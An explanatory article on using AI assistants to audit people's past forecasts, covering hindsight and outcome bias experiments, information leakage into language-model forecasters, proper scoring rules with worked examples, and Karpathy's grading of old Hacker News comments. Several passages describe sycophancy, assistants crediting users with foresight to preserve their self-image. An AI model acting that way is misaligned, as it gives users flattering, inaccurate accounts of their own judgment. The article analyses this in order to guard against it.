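# Can AI assistants audit human forecasting records without hindsight bias?

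## What an audit of past forecasts involves, and where hindsight enters

A forecasting record is everything a person wrote or saved that bears on future events, before anyone knew the outcomes. It includes explicit predictions, vague notes, passing worries and saved articles. Auditing the record means working out afterwards how much foresight it contained. Doing this by rereading is slow. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, can read years of text in minutes, and some people have begun to use one for these audits.

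In a typical request, a person gives an assistant five years of notes and asks which ideas in them, and which sources behind those ideas, predicted well. This is harder to answer because the assistant's training data probably cover much of what happened in those five years, and because the assistant works for the person whose ideas it is judging.

In January 2026 the blogger Daniel Miessler published a grading of every prediction he had made about AI since 2016. His own assistant, Kai Magnus, graded them using an index of more than 3,000 posts and 500 newsletters. In *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, Magnus (2026) warns readers that the assistant is "biased by construction" and offers a fixed five-grade rubric and checkable citations as countermeasures. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, the newsletter writer dantaylorwatt put a year's forecasts to three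 assistants. The same prompt asked for a grade and a short assessment of each prediction and told the assistants to research events up to December 2025. ChatGPT gave 8 out of 10 to a forecast that Google would consolidate its lead in AI video generation and also lead in "world building". It is unclear whether the 8 measures how nearly the forecast came true or how bold it was a year earlier, and a forecast can rate high on one and low on the other.

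### Six steps from notes to verdict

To grade a forecasting record, an auditor has to find the forecasts, turn their words into probabilities, resolve the outcomes, judge how hard each forecast was, compute a score and explain the result. Knowing what happened affects each of these steps differently.

Knowing the outcomes biases an audit as early as the search for forecasts. Five years of notes may hold hundreds of remarks about the future, most of them about things that came to nothing, and a reader who knows which things turned out to matter will notice the remarks about those. In his retrospective, *Everything I've Said About AI Since 2016*, Miessler concedes that grading himself and picking which predictions to include both inflate the score. Published arguments about forecasting have the same weakness. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observed that writers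 who think long-range forecasting works list old forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it hopeless list ones that failed badly. The selection can also be skewed without any knowledge of outcomes. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard*, a Claude-assisted grading of forecasts about AI, notes that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard leans towards numbers and away from strategic claims that may matter more.

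Next the auditor judges how confident each forecast was. Most notes give no number, so the auditor has to infer a probability from phrases like "might well" or "wouldn't surprise me". Knowing the outcome is harmful at this step because it can easily change how these phrases sound. It also has no legitimate use here, since what happened in 2024 cannot change what somebody meant by "might well" in 2022. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasts are often stated too imprecisely for anyone to judge their accuracy.

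Resolution means deciding whether the forecast event happened, which requires knowing the outcome. But the auditor should decide what would count as the event before looking up the outcome. If a note predicts that a bridge will "reopen", the auditor should settle from the note alone whether opening one lane for cyclists would count. An auditor who defines the event while checking the news can stretch the definition to fit the facts. Some forecasts will remain unresolved because the facts are hard to find or events are still under way. Miessler, for example, rates many of his own forecasts no higher than "right so far".

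Correctly predicting that the sun will rise shows no skill, so an audit accounts for difficulty by comparing each forecast with a baseline, such as a base rate or a market price from the time. An auditor can safely know the outcome when looking up a number recorded at the time, but not when estimating the difficulty from memory. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), a study of how to test models on past events, measures difficulty with the crowd forecast made at the time, because that forecast doesn't depend on the model under test. Few personal notes concern questions that had a market or a crowd forecast, though, so somebody has to judge the difficulty of the rest.

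Hindsight can make a reader misjudge both how confident a forecast was and how difficult it was, with opposite effects on the forecaster's credit. A reader who knows that an event happened tends to read a vague note as a firm prediction, which gives the forecaster too much credit. The reader also tends to think the event was going to happen anyway, which makes the prediction look easy and gives the forecaster too little credit. These errors may not cancel out, and correcting only one could make an audit less accurate than correcting neither.

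Computing the score is arithmetic, with the outcome entered as a 0 or a 1. Knowing the outcome does not bias the score as long as the auditor chose the formula beforehand.

The explanation needs the outcome again, because it has to say whether the forecast was a hit or a miss, and the risk now is in how it is worded. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can find the passages in news text that bias a reader, treats hindsight bias as a property of a text. Its listed signs include phrases such as "it was always clear that" and mentions of early warnings that leave out the uncertainty around them. It does not count a retrospective that admits people were divided at the time. An audit with every number correct can still show this bias if it tells someone who wrote three hedged and contradictory notes that they "saw it coming". This flattering account does more damage if it then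 influences the grades, which is a reason to write the explanation last.

### Four distortions and one notebook entry

Four different things can go wrong in an audit, and people often call them all hindsight. An invented entry helps to separate them. On 10 January a person writes, "30% that the old bridge reopens by June." The bridge reopens in May.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable than it was because you know it happened. Suppose the owner of the notes openly tells the auditor that the bridge reopened, then asks how likely that looked in January. The auditor reads the January newspapers and answers 55%, but a reader with the same newspapers who didn't know what happened in May would have answered 35%. Knowing the outcome raised the auditor's estimate by 20 percentage points, even though the outcome was disclosed openly and the auditor wasn't trying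 to please anyone.

Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision or forecast by its result instead of by the information available at the time. Here the auditor still agrees that 30% was the right probability in January, but it marks the reasoning behind the entry as poor because the bridge opened. It would have marked the same reasoning as sound if the bridge had stayed shut.

Foreknowledge leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the auditor through training data, search results or later notes. For example, the owner asks for a fresh baseline forecast as of 10 January, and the auditor searches for pages from before that date. One of those pages includes a paragraph added in May, and the auditor answers 97%. The auditor's reasoning from the available evidence is faultless, but the forecast is useless as a baseline because it relies on information from after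 10 January.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It can occur before the outcome is known. On 11 January, with the bridge still shut, the person could show the entry to the assistant as their own work and get warmer praise than a stranger would for an identical entry. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites earlier research in which models gave more favourable feedback when users said the work was their own. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a social form of sycophancy, the excessive preservation of a user's positive self-image, and an audit of someone's foresight bears directly on that self-image.

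Even careful people can miss leakage. A model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If a forecast resolved before that date, the model may recall the result while appearing to reason towards it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls such answers "accurate but illegitimate" and adds that search makes the problem worse, because date filters rely on unreliable metadata. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows the results of a search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020. One result has the wrong date. Another explains the mechanics of the Electoral College, which is relevant to the query only because of what happened in Washington on 6 January 2021. Even a correctly dated page can therefore reveal something about the future by appearing in the results. Later entries in a notebook can also reveal outcomes,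 as when an entry from 2024 begins "since the bridge reopened".

The effect can be large even when the reader has no bias. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured it with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. A model that saw only pages without leaked information scored 0.24, no better than it did without search. With pages that strongly or directly revealed the answer, its score improved to 0.108. An auditor using such a model as the baseline would conclude that the owner of the notes had missed things any competent reader could see.

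### What outcome knowledge does to people

The evidence on hindsight bias begins with the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with a final sentence that reported a different outcome to each group as true, so three of the four were told something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage.

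Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, on four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told that an outcome had happened rated it likelier than students who read no report. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. The largest was for the Gurkha war, where the probability given to a British victory went from 33.8% to 57.2%. On average, a report roughly doubled the odds students gave an outcome, which would raise a probability of 20% to about 33%. The students cannot have been recognising the true outcome, because most of the reported outcomes were false.

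The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the larger the factor by which a report of it raised the odds students gave it. If auditors behave like these students, they will most understate the difficulty of predicting surprising events, which are the ones a good source deserves most credit for predicting. The reports also changed how relevant particular facts seemed. A group of Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of a sentence in the Gurkha passage saying that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, they gave it 4.28 without an outcome, 5.78 after a report of British victory and 4.11 after a report of Gurkha victory. An auditor makes the same kind of judgment when searching notes for revealing remarks.

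In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The rise was still 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than before. The third experiment was the closest to an audit. Students who knew the outcome guessed what other students, who did not know it, had answered, and they overshot by 8.7 points. Fischhoff concluded that judges are largely unaware of how outcome knowledge affects them, though he acknowledged that the second experiment alone could equally be explained by judges noticing the effect but being unable to undo it. In either case, an audit can't rely much on a judge's assurance that they have set the outcome aside. Yudkowsky's post *Hindsight bias* describes a similar problem in legal judgments, citing an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski on whether a city should have guarded against a flood. Of the people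 who knew the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent, compared with 56% of those who were also explicitly warned against hindsight.

The size of Fischhoff's well-known effect is still uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to replicate it. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. The other two attempts failed. In one, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome; pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. These failures don't overturn the bias itself, which had been the subject of over 800 papers by 2012. But they are a reason not to assume that the shift of "about eleven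 points" would be the same for a new kind of judge, such as an AI assistant.

### Judging the forecast by its result

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested how outcomes affect people's judgment of a decision when they are given the probabilities, rather than having to estimate them as Fischhoff's students did. Their 1988 paper, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition and an operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The physician decides to operate. Twenty undergraduates rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher after a success. The students had the same information as the physician, so the outcome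 was not evidence of whether the decision was good.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight of their 20 participants whether outcomes should count when judging a decision. Seven said no, but those seven still showed outcome bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias again. Based on the replications so far, this finding looks more reliable than Fischhoff's.

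Scoring a single forecast against its outcome is a form of outcome bias, since the bridge reopening is very weak evidence of whether 30% was a good number. The problem shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. If sixty of a hundred events that somebody put at 30% happen, the numbers were probably bad, however good the reasoning in the notes. Baron and Hershey themselves accept outcomes as fair evidence when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. A judge reading old notes is often in that position, since people rarely write down everything behind a hunch. So an audit may use results to grade a long record or a source that the person consulted many times, but it should not use them to call one entry wise or foolish.

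### Which parts can apply to a model

In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs (2012) divide the bias into three levels, with the later levels building on the earlier ones. The first is misremembering one's own earlier judgment (memory distortion), the second is believing that the event was bound to happen (inevitability), and the third is believing that one could personally have predicted it (foreseeability). They consider the evidence for separating the levels still sparse.

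A model that never made the forecast has no earlier estimate of its own to misremember, but the owner of the notes does. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. An assistant that asks the owner "how sure were you when you wrote this?" therefore brings the owner's memory distortion into the audit. A model can also make the same false claim ("you said it would happen") by misreporting a note, but anyone can check that against the page.

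The inevitability component of hindsight bias applies fully to language models. It is a claim about the world, and it requires only that the judge know the outcome and have a story that leads to it. Roese and Vohs report that better stories produce greater bias, and language models readily produce fluent causal stories. Experiments are needed to show whether models actually shift their estimates as people do. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 paper, traces the bias to people not realising how much an event has changed their perception of the world. A model trained after the event has no earlier perception to compare with, so if anything it starts from a worse position than Fischhoff's students, who had lived for a time without knowing the answer.

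Foreseeability applies to models in a different form. In people, it is a belief about their own ability to predict events, and self-esteem influences it. According to Roese and Vohs, people who were in control of a failure tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders to an election or a match tend to say that they knew all along. Someone who keeps notes on world events is nearly always a bystander. A model may have no self-esteem to protect, but sycophancy can lead it to credit its user with foresight. Hiding the outcome from the model would weaken the hindsight bias in that judgment but would not reduce the sycophancy.

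## Scoring a notebook by fixed rules: a worked example

Once the auditor has fixed a formula, scoring is just arithmetic, so hindsight at the other steps can affect the score only through the inputs. A reader who knows the outcomes might shift those inputs by a few percentage points without noticing. An auditor can test the effect by making similar shifts deliberately and recalculating the score. In an example with five invented notes, these small shifts change the score substantially.

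### Two scores for a probability

Let p be the probability that a note gave to an event, and let o be the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The Brier score of the note is

(p − o)²

and the Brier score of a record is the average over its notes. A note that gave 70% scores 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the note gave to what happened. If p is the probability given to the event, the score is ln(p) if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores −0.357 in the first case and −1.204 in the second. Higher is better, unlike with the Brier score. The best possible log score is 0, for someone who was certain and right.

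Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, gives the example of a rule under which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A fair die shows a six one time in six. Under this rule, somebody who says 17% for a six scores 0.72 on average, while somebody who says 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. An auditor who gives marks for how sure the writer was of the right answer is using much the same rule.

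To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose the event's true probability is t. The note's expected score is then

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = (p − t)² + t(1 − t)

The last term does not depend on the note, and (p − t)² is zero only when p equals t. The expected log score is t ln(p) + (1 − t) ln(1 − p). As p rises, this changes at the rate t/p − (1 − t)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below t and negative when p is above it, so the expected log score is highest when p equals t.

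Under an improper scoring rule, people who exaggerated will on average score better than people who wrote down the right number, even if they were writing private notes and not trying to win points. An audit that used such a rule would pick out the wrong notes and the wrong sources.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows how to build a proper rule from any suitable convex function, so propriety alone does not settle which rule to use. In practice, the two scores here differ in how they treat confident mistakes. Metaculus points out that under the log score, a forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses a further 2.3 if wrong. That is awkward for notes written in words, because nobody can tell whether "certainly" meant 99% or 99.9%. Metaculus restricts forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.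 An auditor working from words has reason to set a narrower range, and to do so before looking at any outcomes.

### Five notes

The inferred probabilities in the table below are a reader's best estimates of what five notes meant. The baselines could be market prices from the days the owner wrote the notes.

| Note | Inferred probability | Baseline | Outcome | Note's Brier score | Baseline's Brier score |
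|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | | 0.238 | 0.278 |

The Brier skill score puts the two averages together:

skill = 1 − (record's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

Skill is 1 for a perfect record, 0 for one that matches the baseline, and negative for a worse one. Here it is 1 − 0.238/0.278 = 0.144, so the forecasts in the notes were a little more accurate than the market's.

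More than two thirds of the notes' total penalty comes from note 4, which gave 90% to something that didn't happen, so the choice of scoring rule matters. Answering 50% to everything would give a Brier score of 0.25 and an average log score of −0.693. The notes have a better Brier score, 0.238, but a worse log score, −0.750. Both rules are proper, so an auditor who chose between them after seeing the results could report that the notes did better or worse than answering 50% every time.

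### The same hindsight, flattering and punishing

Suppose the reader knows the outcomes, and this moves each inferred probability 0.1 towards what happened, about the average shift among Fischhoff's students. If an event took place, the reader takes "probably" to mean 0.8 instead of 0.7. Alternatively, the reader might interpret the notes correctly but misjudge how hard the forecasts were, which moves the baselines by 0.1.

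| What the reader shifts by 0.1 | Notes' Brier score | Baseline's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.238 | 0.278 | 0.144 |
| The notes | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.410 |
| The baselines | 0.238 | 0.188 | −0.266 |
| Both | 0.164 | 0.188 | 0.128 |

Interpreting the notes with hindsight nearly triples the forecaster's measured skill, while using hindsight to judge difficulty makes a forecaster who beat the market appear to have done clearly worse than it. Both changes occur even though the outcomes are unchanged and the arithmetic is correct in every row.

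This result generalizes beyond the five notes. Suppose the reader moves every probability p a fraction h of the way to the outcome o, giving p + h(o − p). This multiplies the distance between each probability and its outcome by (1 − h). Since the Brier score squares that distance, the score is multiplied by (1 − h)². If the reader moves each probability a fifth of the way, the Brier score falls to 64% of its true value, and a record no better than its baseline appears to have a skill of 0.36.

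If the reader moves the baselines by the same fraction, the two factors of (1 − h)² cancel and the skill score is exactly right, even though both Brier scores are too good. The bottom row of the table, where the shift was a fixed 0.1, comes close to this. But the cancellation requires the reader to be equally biased about the forecasts and the baselines, so correcting only one of them removes it. An auditor who replaces remembered difficulty with recorded market prices, but doesn't change how the notes are read, moves from the bottom row to the second and raises the reported skill from 0.128 to 0.410. Recorded baselines are still worth having, but they need to be paired with readers who infer the probabilities without knowing the outcomes.

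### What the baseline can and can't do

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores of this form are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. This happens because the divisor also depends on the outcome. Suppose a notebook has a single note about an event with a baseline of 20%, and its writer thinks the chance is 50%. The baseline's Brier score will be 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so after dividing by it, a given squared error counts sixteen times as much when the event doesn't happen. The writer would get the best expected skill score by putting down about 6% instead of 50%.

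The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that with many independent notes, the divisor becomes nearly constant and the gain from such distortion becomes negligible. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) discusses Robert Winkler's correction, which gives each forecast its own weight, calculated from the baseline. For a short notebook, subtracting is simpler than dividing. The baseline's score minus the record's, here 0.278 − 0.238 = 0.040, remains proper because the writer's forecasts cannot change the baseline's score.

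The baseline also has to date from the same time as the note. The blog Astral Codex Ten looked at 25 predictions for 2021 by the journalist Matthew Yglesias, some of which Metaculus had also put to its users. Yglesias wrote the predictions in late December and Metaculus opened its questions in February, so its users had two more months of news and had also seen Yglesias's numbers. An auditor who uses the first market price available after a note gives the baseline a similar but smaller advantage.

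Forecasting platforms can correct for easy questions because many people answer the same ones. For example, *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) standardises each forecaster's Brier score against everyone else's on that question. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger use market forecasts, where available, to adjust for difficulty, so that good performance on an easy question earns less credit. For most private notes, somebody has to rate the difficulty instead, perhaps on a scale of 1 to 5. The third row of the table shows the risk of letting a person or model who knows the outcomes do this.

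### What reading a source was worth

The owner of a notebook often wants to know which sources to keep reading. Counting how often a source turned out to be right doesn't answer this, because it may only have repeated what the owner already believed. The predictive value of a source is the improvement it made to the reader's probabilities, and the log score measures this by subtraction:

value = log score after reading − log score before reading

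Suppose a reader thinks an event has a 50% chance, reads an article and moves to 70%. If the event happens, the article scores ln(0.7) − ln(0.5) = +0.336. If it doesn't, the article scores ln(0.3) − ln(0.5) = −0.511. The loss is larger than the gain, so the event has to happen more than 60% of the time for articles that move readers from 50% to 70% to score above zero on average. The average score is +0.082 if the true chance was 70%, and −0.087 if it was still 50% and the article was merely persuasive.

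The same subtraction appears in several parts of economics. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) defines information gain as the expected difference in payment between the later prediction and the earlier one. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) notes that, if the new prediction is correct, this expected gain under the log score equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The 0.082 comes from this formula.

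Log scores also add up over successive readings. If a second article moves the owner's forecast from 70% to 72% and the event happens, it scores a further 0.028, and the two articles together score exactly as much as a single move from 50% to 72%. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a prediction market scheme by Robin Hanson that similarly pays forecasters for how much they improve or worsen the current forecast, and so avoids paying twice for the same information. Under this rule, the second newspaper to report a story scores almost nothing. That seems right as a measure of what reading it added, but it is a poor measure of the newspaper's quality, since the newspaper might have scored the full 0.336 if the owner had opened it first.

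The score needs dated evidence of four things: a question with a deadline, the reader's probability before opening the source, the probability afterwards, and the source's text as it stood that day. A link is poor evidence of that text because it can lead to information from after that day, a problem that a copy saved at the time avoids. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned every two days for 150 open prediction-market questions. They repeated the searches with date filters after the questions had settled, and the results all but stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

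Most notebooks lack the "before" probability. The owner may save an article with the note "this changes things", or with no comment at all. Such an entry can count toward the notebook's score if a reader can infer a probability from it, but not toward the article's score. Asking the owner to recall the earlier probability introduces memory distortion, and asking a reader who knows the outcome is no better. In the example above, a reader who thinks in hindsight that the event always had a 60% chance would cut the article's value from 0.336 to 0.154. One who inflates the "after" figure to 80% would raise it to 0.470.

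A possible substitute is to have a language model forecast the question twice, once without the saved text and once with it. The difference measures how much the text helped the model, but only if the model doesn't already know the outcome. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, ran such a comparison on 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. The small open models they tested often moved in the right direction but much less than human forecasters did, so they would have undervalued a good source. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news sometimes made models' forecasts worse, for instance because they relied on rumours. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), news sources improved the average Brier score, though not in every case. Models that saw only market data did almost as well as models that also saw news, so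 a reader who has already looked at the market price has less to learn from an article.

Removing an article from the prompt and measuring how the forecast changes is a more reliable way to tell whether the article influenced the model than asking the model to explain. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this with a model trained for forecasting. In 23% of the cases where removing articles had a large effect on the forecast, the model's written reasoning stayed the same.

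Yuan and colleagues object to scoring a single update against the final outcome, because a reader who rightly stayed doubtful after a weak piece of news loses points if the unlikely event happens. They instead compare each update with the change in a crowd's forecast over the same period. Their objection is sound for one article, and it applies equally to calling a single note wise or foolish. Over many articles the luck averages out, and scoring by outcomes has the advantage of not assuming that the crowd read the news correctly.

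A source can have a measurable effect. Tao and colleagues kept the evidence and the model fixed and found that switching search services changed the Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between the four models they tested.

### Scoring only the memorable notes

A proper scoring rule keeps its guarantee only if the auditor chooses which forecasts to score without looking at the outcomes. People usually choose after seeing the outcomes. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, much of the attention went to economists who had predicted it, and the public credited them with superior ability. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why choosing forecasts this way is a mistake.

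Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations, each made up of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a larger part that was pure chance. One forecaster knew the predictable part and used it perfectly. Another ignored it and always forecast the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but deliberately added 2.5 to it every time, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the observations. Over all cases, their mean squared errors were 0.67, 0.99 and 6.96, so the extremist was the worst. When only the highest 5% of the observations were scored, the errors were 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, and the extremist came first. The ranking by log score reversed in the same way, even though the log score is proper.

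The reason is that selecting by outcome amounts to multiplying the score by a weight that depends on what happened, and this makes a proper rule improper. For yes-or-no notes the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an auditor includes every note about an event that happened, but only one in ten of the notes about events that didn't, because the rest are easy to overlook. For an event with a true probability of 20%, the forecast with the best expected score is then

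0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 71%

In a hypothetical example, two people each wrote about the same 100 possible disasters, of which 20 happened. A careful writer gave each disaster a 20% chance, and an alarmist gave each 70%. Over all 100, the careful writer has a Brier score of 0.16 and the alarmist 0.41, where lower is better. If the auditor remembers only the 20 disasters that happened and 8 of the 80 that didn't, the careful writer scores 0.47 and the alarmist 0.20. An assistant that searches five years of notes for "what you said about the things that mattered" would make this selection without being asked.

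Lerch and colleagues add that the reversal occurs when events are hard to predict. When the predictable part was large enough, the perfect forecaster stayed ahead even on the extreme cases. Most world events that people write notes about are hard to predict. Scoring the hits and misses separately does not help either, because *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation.

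An auditor can safely select notes by their forecasts, scoring every note that gave more than 80%, for example, or every note about banks, including those that survived. The auditor may also weight the notes, if the weights are set from the notes alone. Metaculus similarly says that giving more weight afterwards to the days before a question resolved is not proper.

Open deadlines produce a less obvious version of the problem. By 2026, a 2022 note that something will happen "by 2030" can have come true but cannot have failed. If an audit that year scores every resolved note, it includes the early successes and leaves out the notes that are still open, which favours whoever gave high probabilities. Metaculus gives the example of someone with a 20% chance of being fired this week and a small chance later in the year. If scoring stops when the question resolves, claiming 99% in the first week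 scores 68 points on average and the honest forecast scores 36. If the weeks after resolution count as zeros, the honest forecast scores 56 and the 99% claim scores 48. For a notebook, the simplest remedy is to leave out every note whose deadline has not passed, including those that have already come true.

### How many notes are enough

The five notes beat their baseline by 0.040. If the baselines were exactly right and the owner's departures from them were mistakes, the notes would still have had a 28% chance of beating the baseline by at least that much, calculated from all 32 possible combinations of outcomes. So the record is weak evidence of skill, even with perfect reading of the notes and perfect baselines.

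MacKay's *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a way to work out how many forecasts would be enough. It compares someone who knows the true probabilities with someone who is always ten percentage points off, on questions that are really 50–50. The error worsens the second person's score by only 0.01 per question on average, while luck moves it by 0.1 in either direction. If the second person says 60% every time, they score better than the first over five questions whenever at least three of the events happen, which is half the time. Over twenty questions, they score better 25% of the time. MacKay puts their chance of scoring better at about 16% over 100 questions and 2% over 400.

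In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, and an audit compares two sets of forecasts, such as the notes and the baseline. Let δ be the typical difference between them (the root mean square, to be exact) and N the number of forecasts. MacKay shows that the gap between their average Brier scores has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. If one of the two sets is exactly right, its expected advantage is δ². For this advantage to be twice the standard deviation, N has to be about

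4/δ²

That gives 400 notes when the two typically differ by 0.1, and 1,600 when they differ by 0.05. In the five-note example δ is 0.126, so about 250 notes are needed. The formula overestimates the number for events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible, because their standard deviation is smaller. Even so, someone who mostly agrees with the market will need a very long notebook to show that they are better than it.

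These numbers assume independent events. Ten notes about one election are closer to one forecast than to ten, so Tao and colleagues kept at most one question for each real-world event. It also takes many notes to check whether the events someone rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster wrote ten such notes, anywhere from one to five could easily come true. Bastani and colleagues, who run the ForecastBench benchmark, give models 500 questions every two weeks and still wait for about 50 days of forecasts before ranking a new model.

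Ranking sources is harder than judging one record, because one source has to come first. In a notebook that cites thirty sources four or five times each, one will look best by chance alone. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments of about 100 events with many contestants and found that the winner is less likely than people would expect to be one of the few best forecasters. MacKay won his own department's tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by 0.002, and thinks he probably got lucky.

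A longer record reduces the effect of luck but not of hindsight. With 400 notes that typically differ from their baselines by 0.1, chance moves the gap in Brier scores by about 0.005. If the notes resemble the five above, a reader who shifts every note 0.1 towards its outcome would still improve the record's Brier score by 0.074. The audit would then report a large, statistically significant advantage that came from the reader rather than the notes.

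## Grading Hacker News comments ten years later

In December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was reading ten-year-old discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and grading them in his head for foresight. He pasted one into ChatGPT and liked its analysis better than his own. *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) describes how he then automated the grading. In about three hours, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program that downloaded the 30 front-page articles and their comments for each day of December 2015 and sent each discussion to GPT-5.1 Thinking as a single query. The 930 queries cost about $58, or six cents each.

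Karpathy prompted the model to use "our benefit of hindsight" and write six sections: a summary of the discussion, research into what became of the topic, awards for the "Most prescient" and "Most wrong" comments, anything else notable, letter grades for individual commenters, and a rating of how interesting the discussion was in retrospect. The program combined each account's grades into a ranking of 1,505 people. Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* presents them as "the most prescient Hacker News commenters" and prints the model's reasons for their grades. The commenters weren't the ones prompting the model, so any effect of hindsight on their grades should be largely separate from sycophancy.

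### Six steps in one query

Karpathy's program did only the arithmetic, one of the six steps in an audit. The model did the rest in a single response, finding the forecasts, interpreting them, resolving them, judging their difficulty and explaining the result. It wrote its account of what had happened before it gave any grades, and Karpathy's *HN Time Capsule* (2025), the project's front page, says it had a web browser to help. The model had therefore already described the outcome when it chose whom to grade, decided how confident they had been and judged how hard their forecasts were.

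The prompt did not define what counted as a prediction, and nobody had listed the forecasts beforehand. The model could therefore pick out remarks about things that turned out to matter, and this kind of selection can rank an alarmist above a careful forecaster.

The model didn't turn anyone's words into a probability either. In the Hacker News thread about the project, a user called karmickoala compared several grades with the original comments. One commenter got a C- for writing in 2015 that Apple's programming language Swift "could become a serious Javascript competitor". The rest of the comment says how pleasant Swift is and how nice it would be to see it on servers, so karmickoala took it for a wish. Even if it was a forecast, its quality depends on what probability "could" meant. At 10% its Brier score is an excellent 0.01, and at 60% it is a poor 0.36.

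In another of karmickoala's examples, the model resolved a forecast when it already knew the outcome. Steve Ballmer, a former head of Microsoft, had said that the iPhone would not win a significant market share. A commenter in 2015 called him "kind of right" and linked to figures that gave Android 79% of the market and Apple's system 14%. The model gave the comment a D on the grounds that the iPhone's dominance of profits and the premium segment by 2025 satisfied "any reasonable definition" of significant. But profits are not market share, and a definition settled in 2015 might not have included them.

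The grading also had no baseline, so a safe forecast could earn the same A as a daring one. 8organicbits noted that this would rank the least surprising comments highest. The user pjc50, in 250th place, credited the result mostly to betting on the status quo. Rperry2174 concluded from the grades that "boring" opinions age best. That may be true, but grades that ignore difficulty would favour boring opinions even if the bold commenters were the better forecasters. jacquesm suggested giving more credit to somebody who turned out right when fifty others in the thread disagreed. The number who disagreed would be a crude baseline, but it would at least date from 2015.

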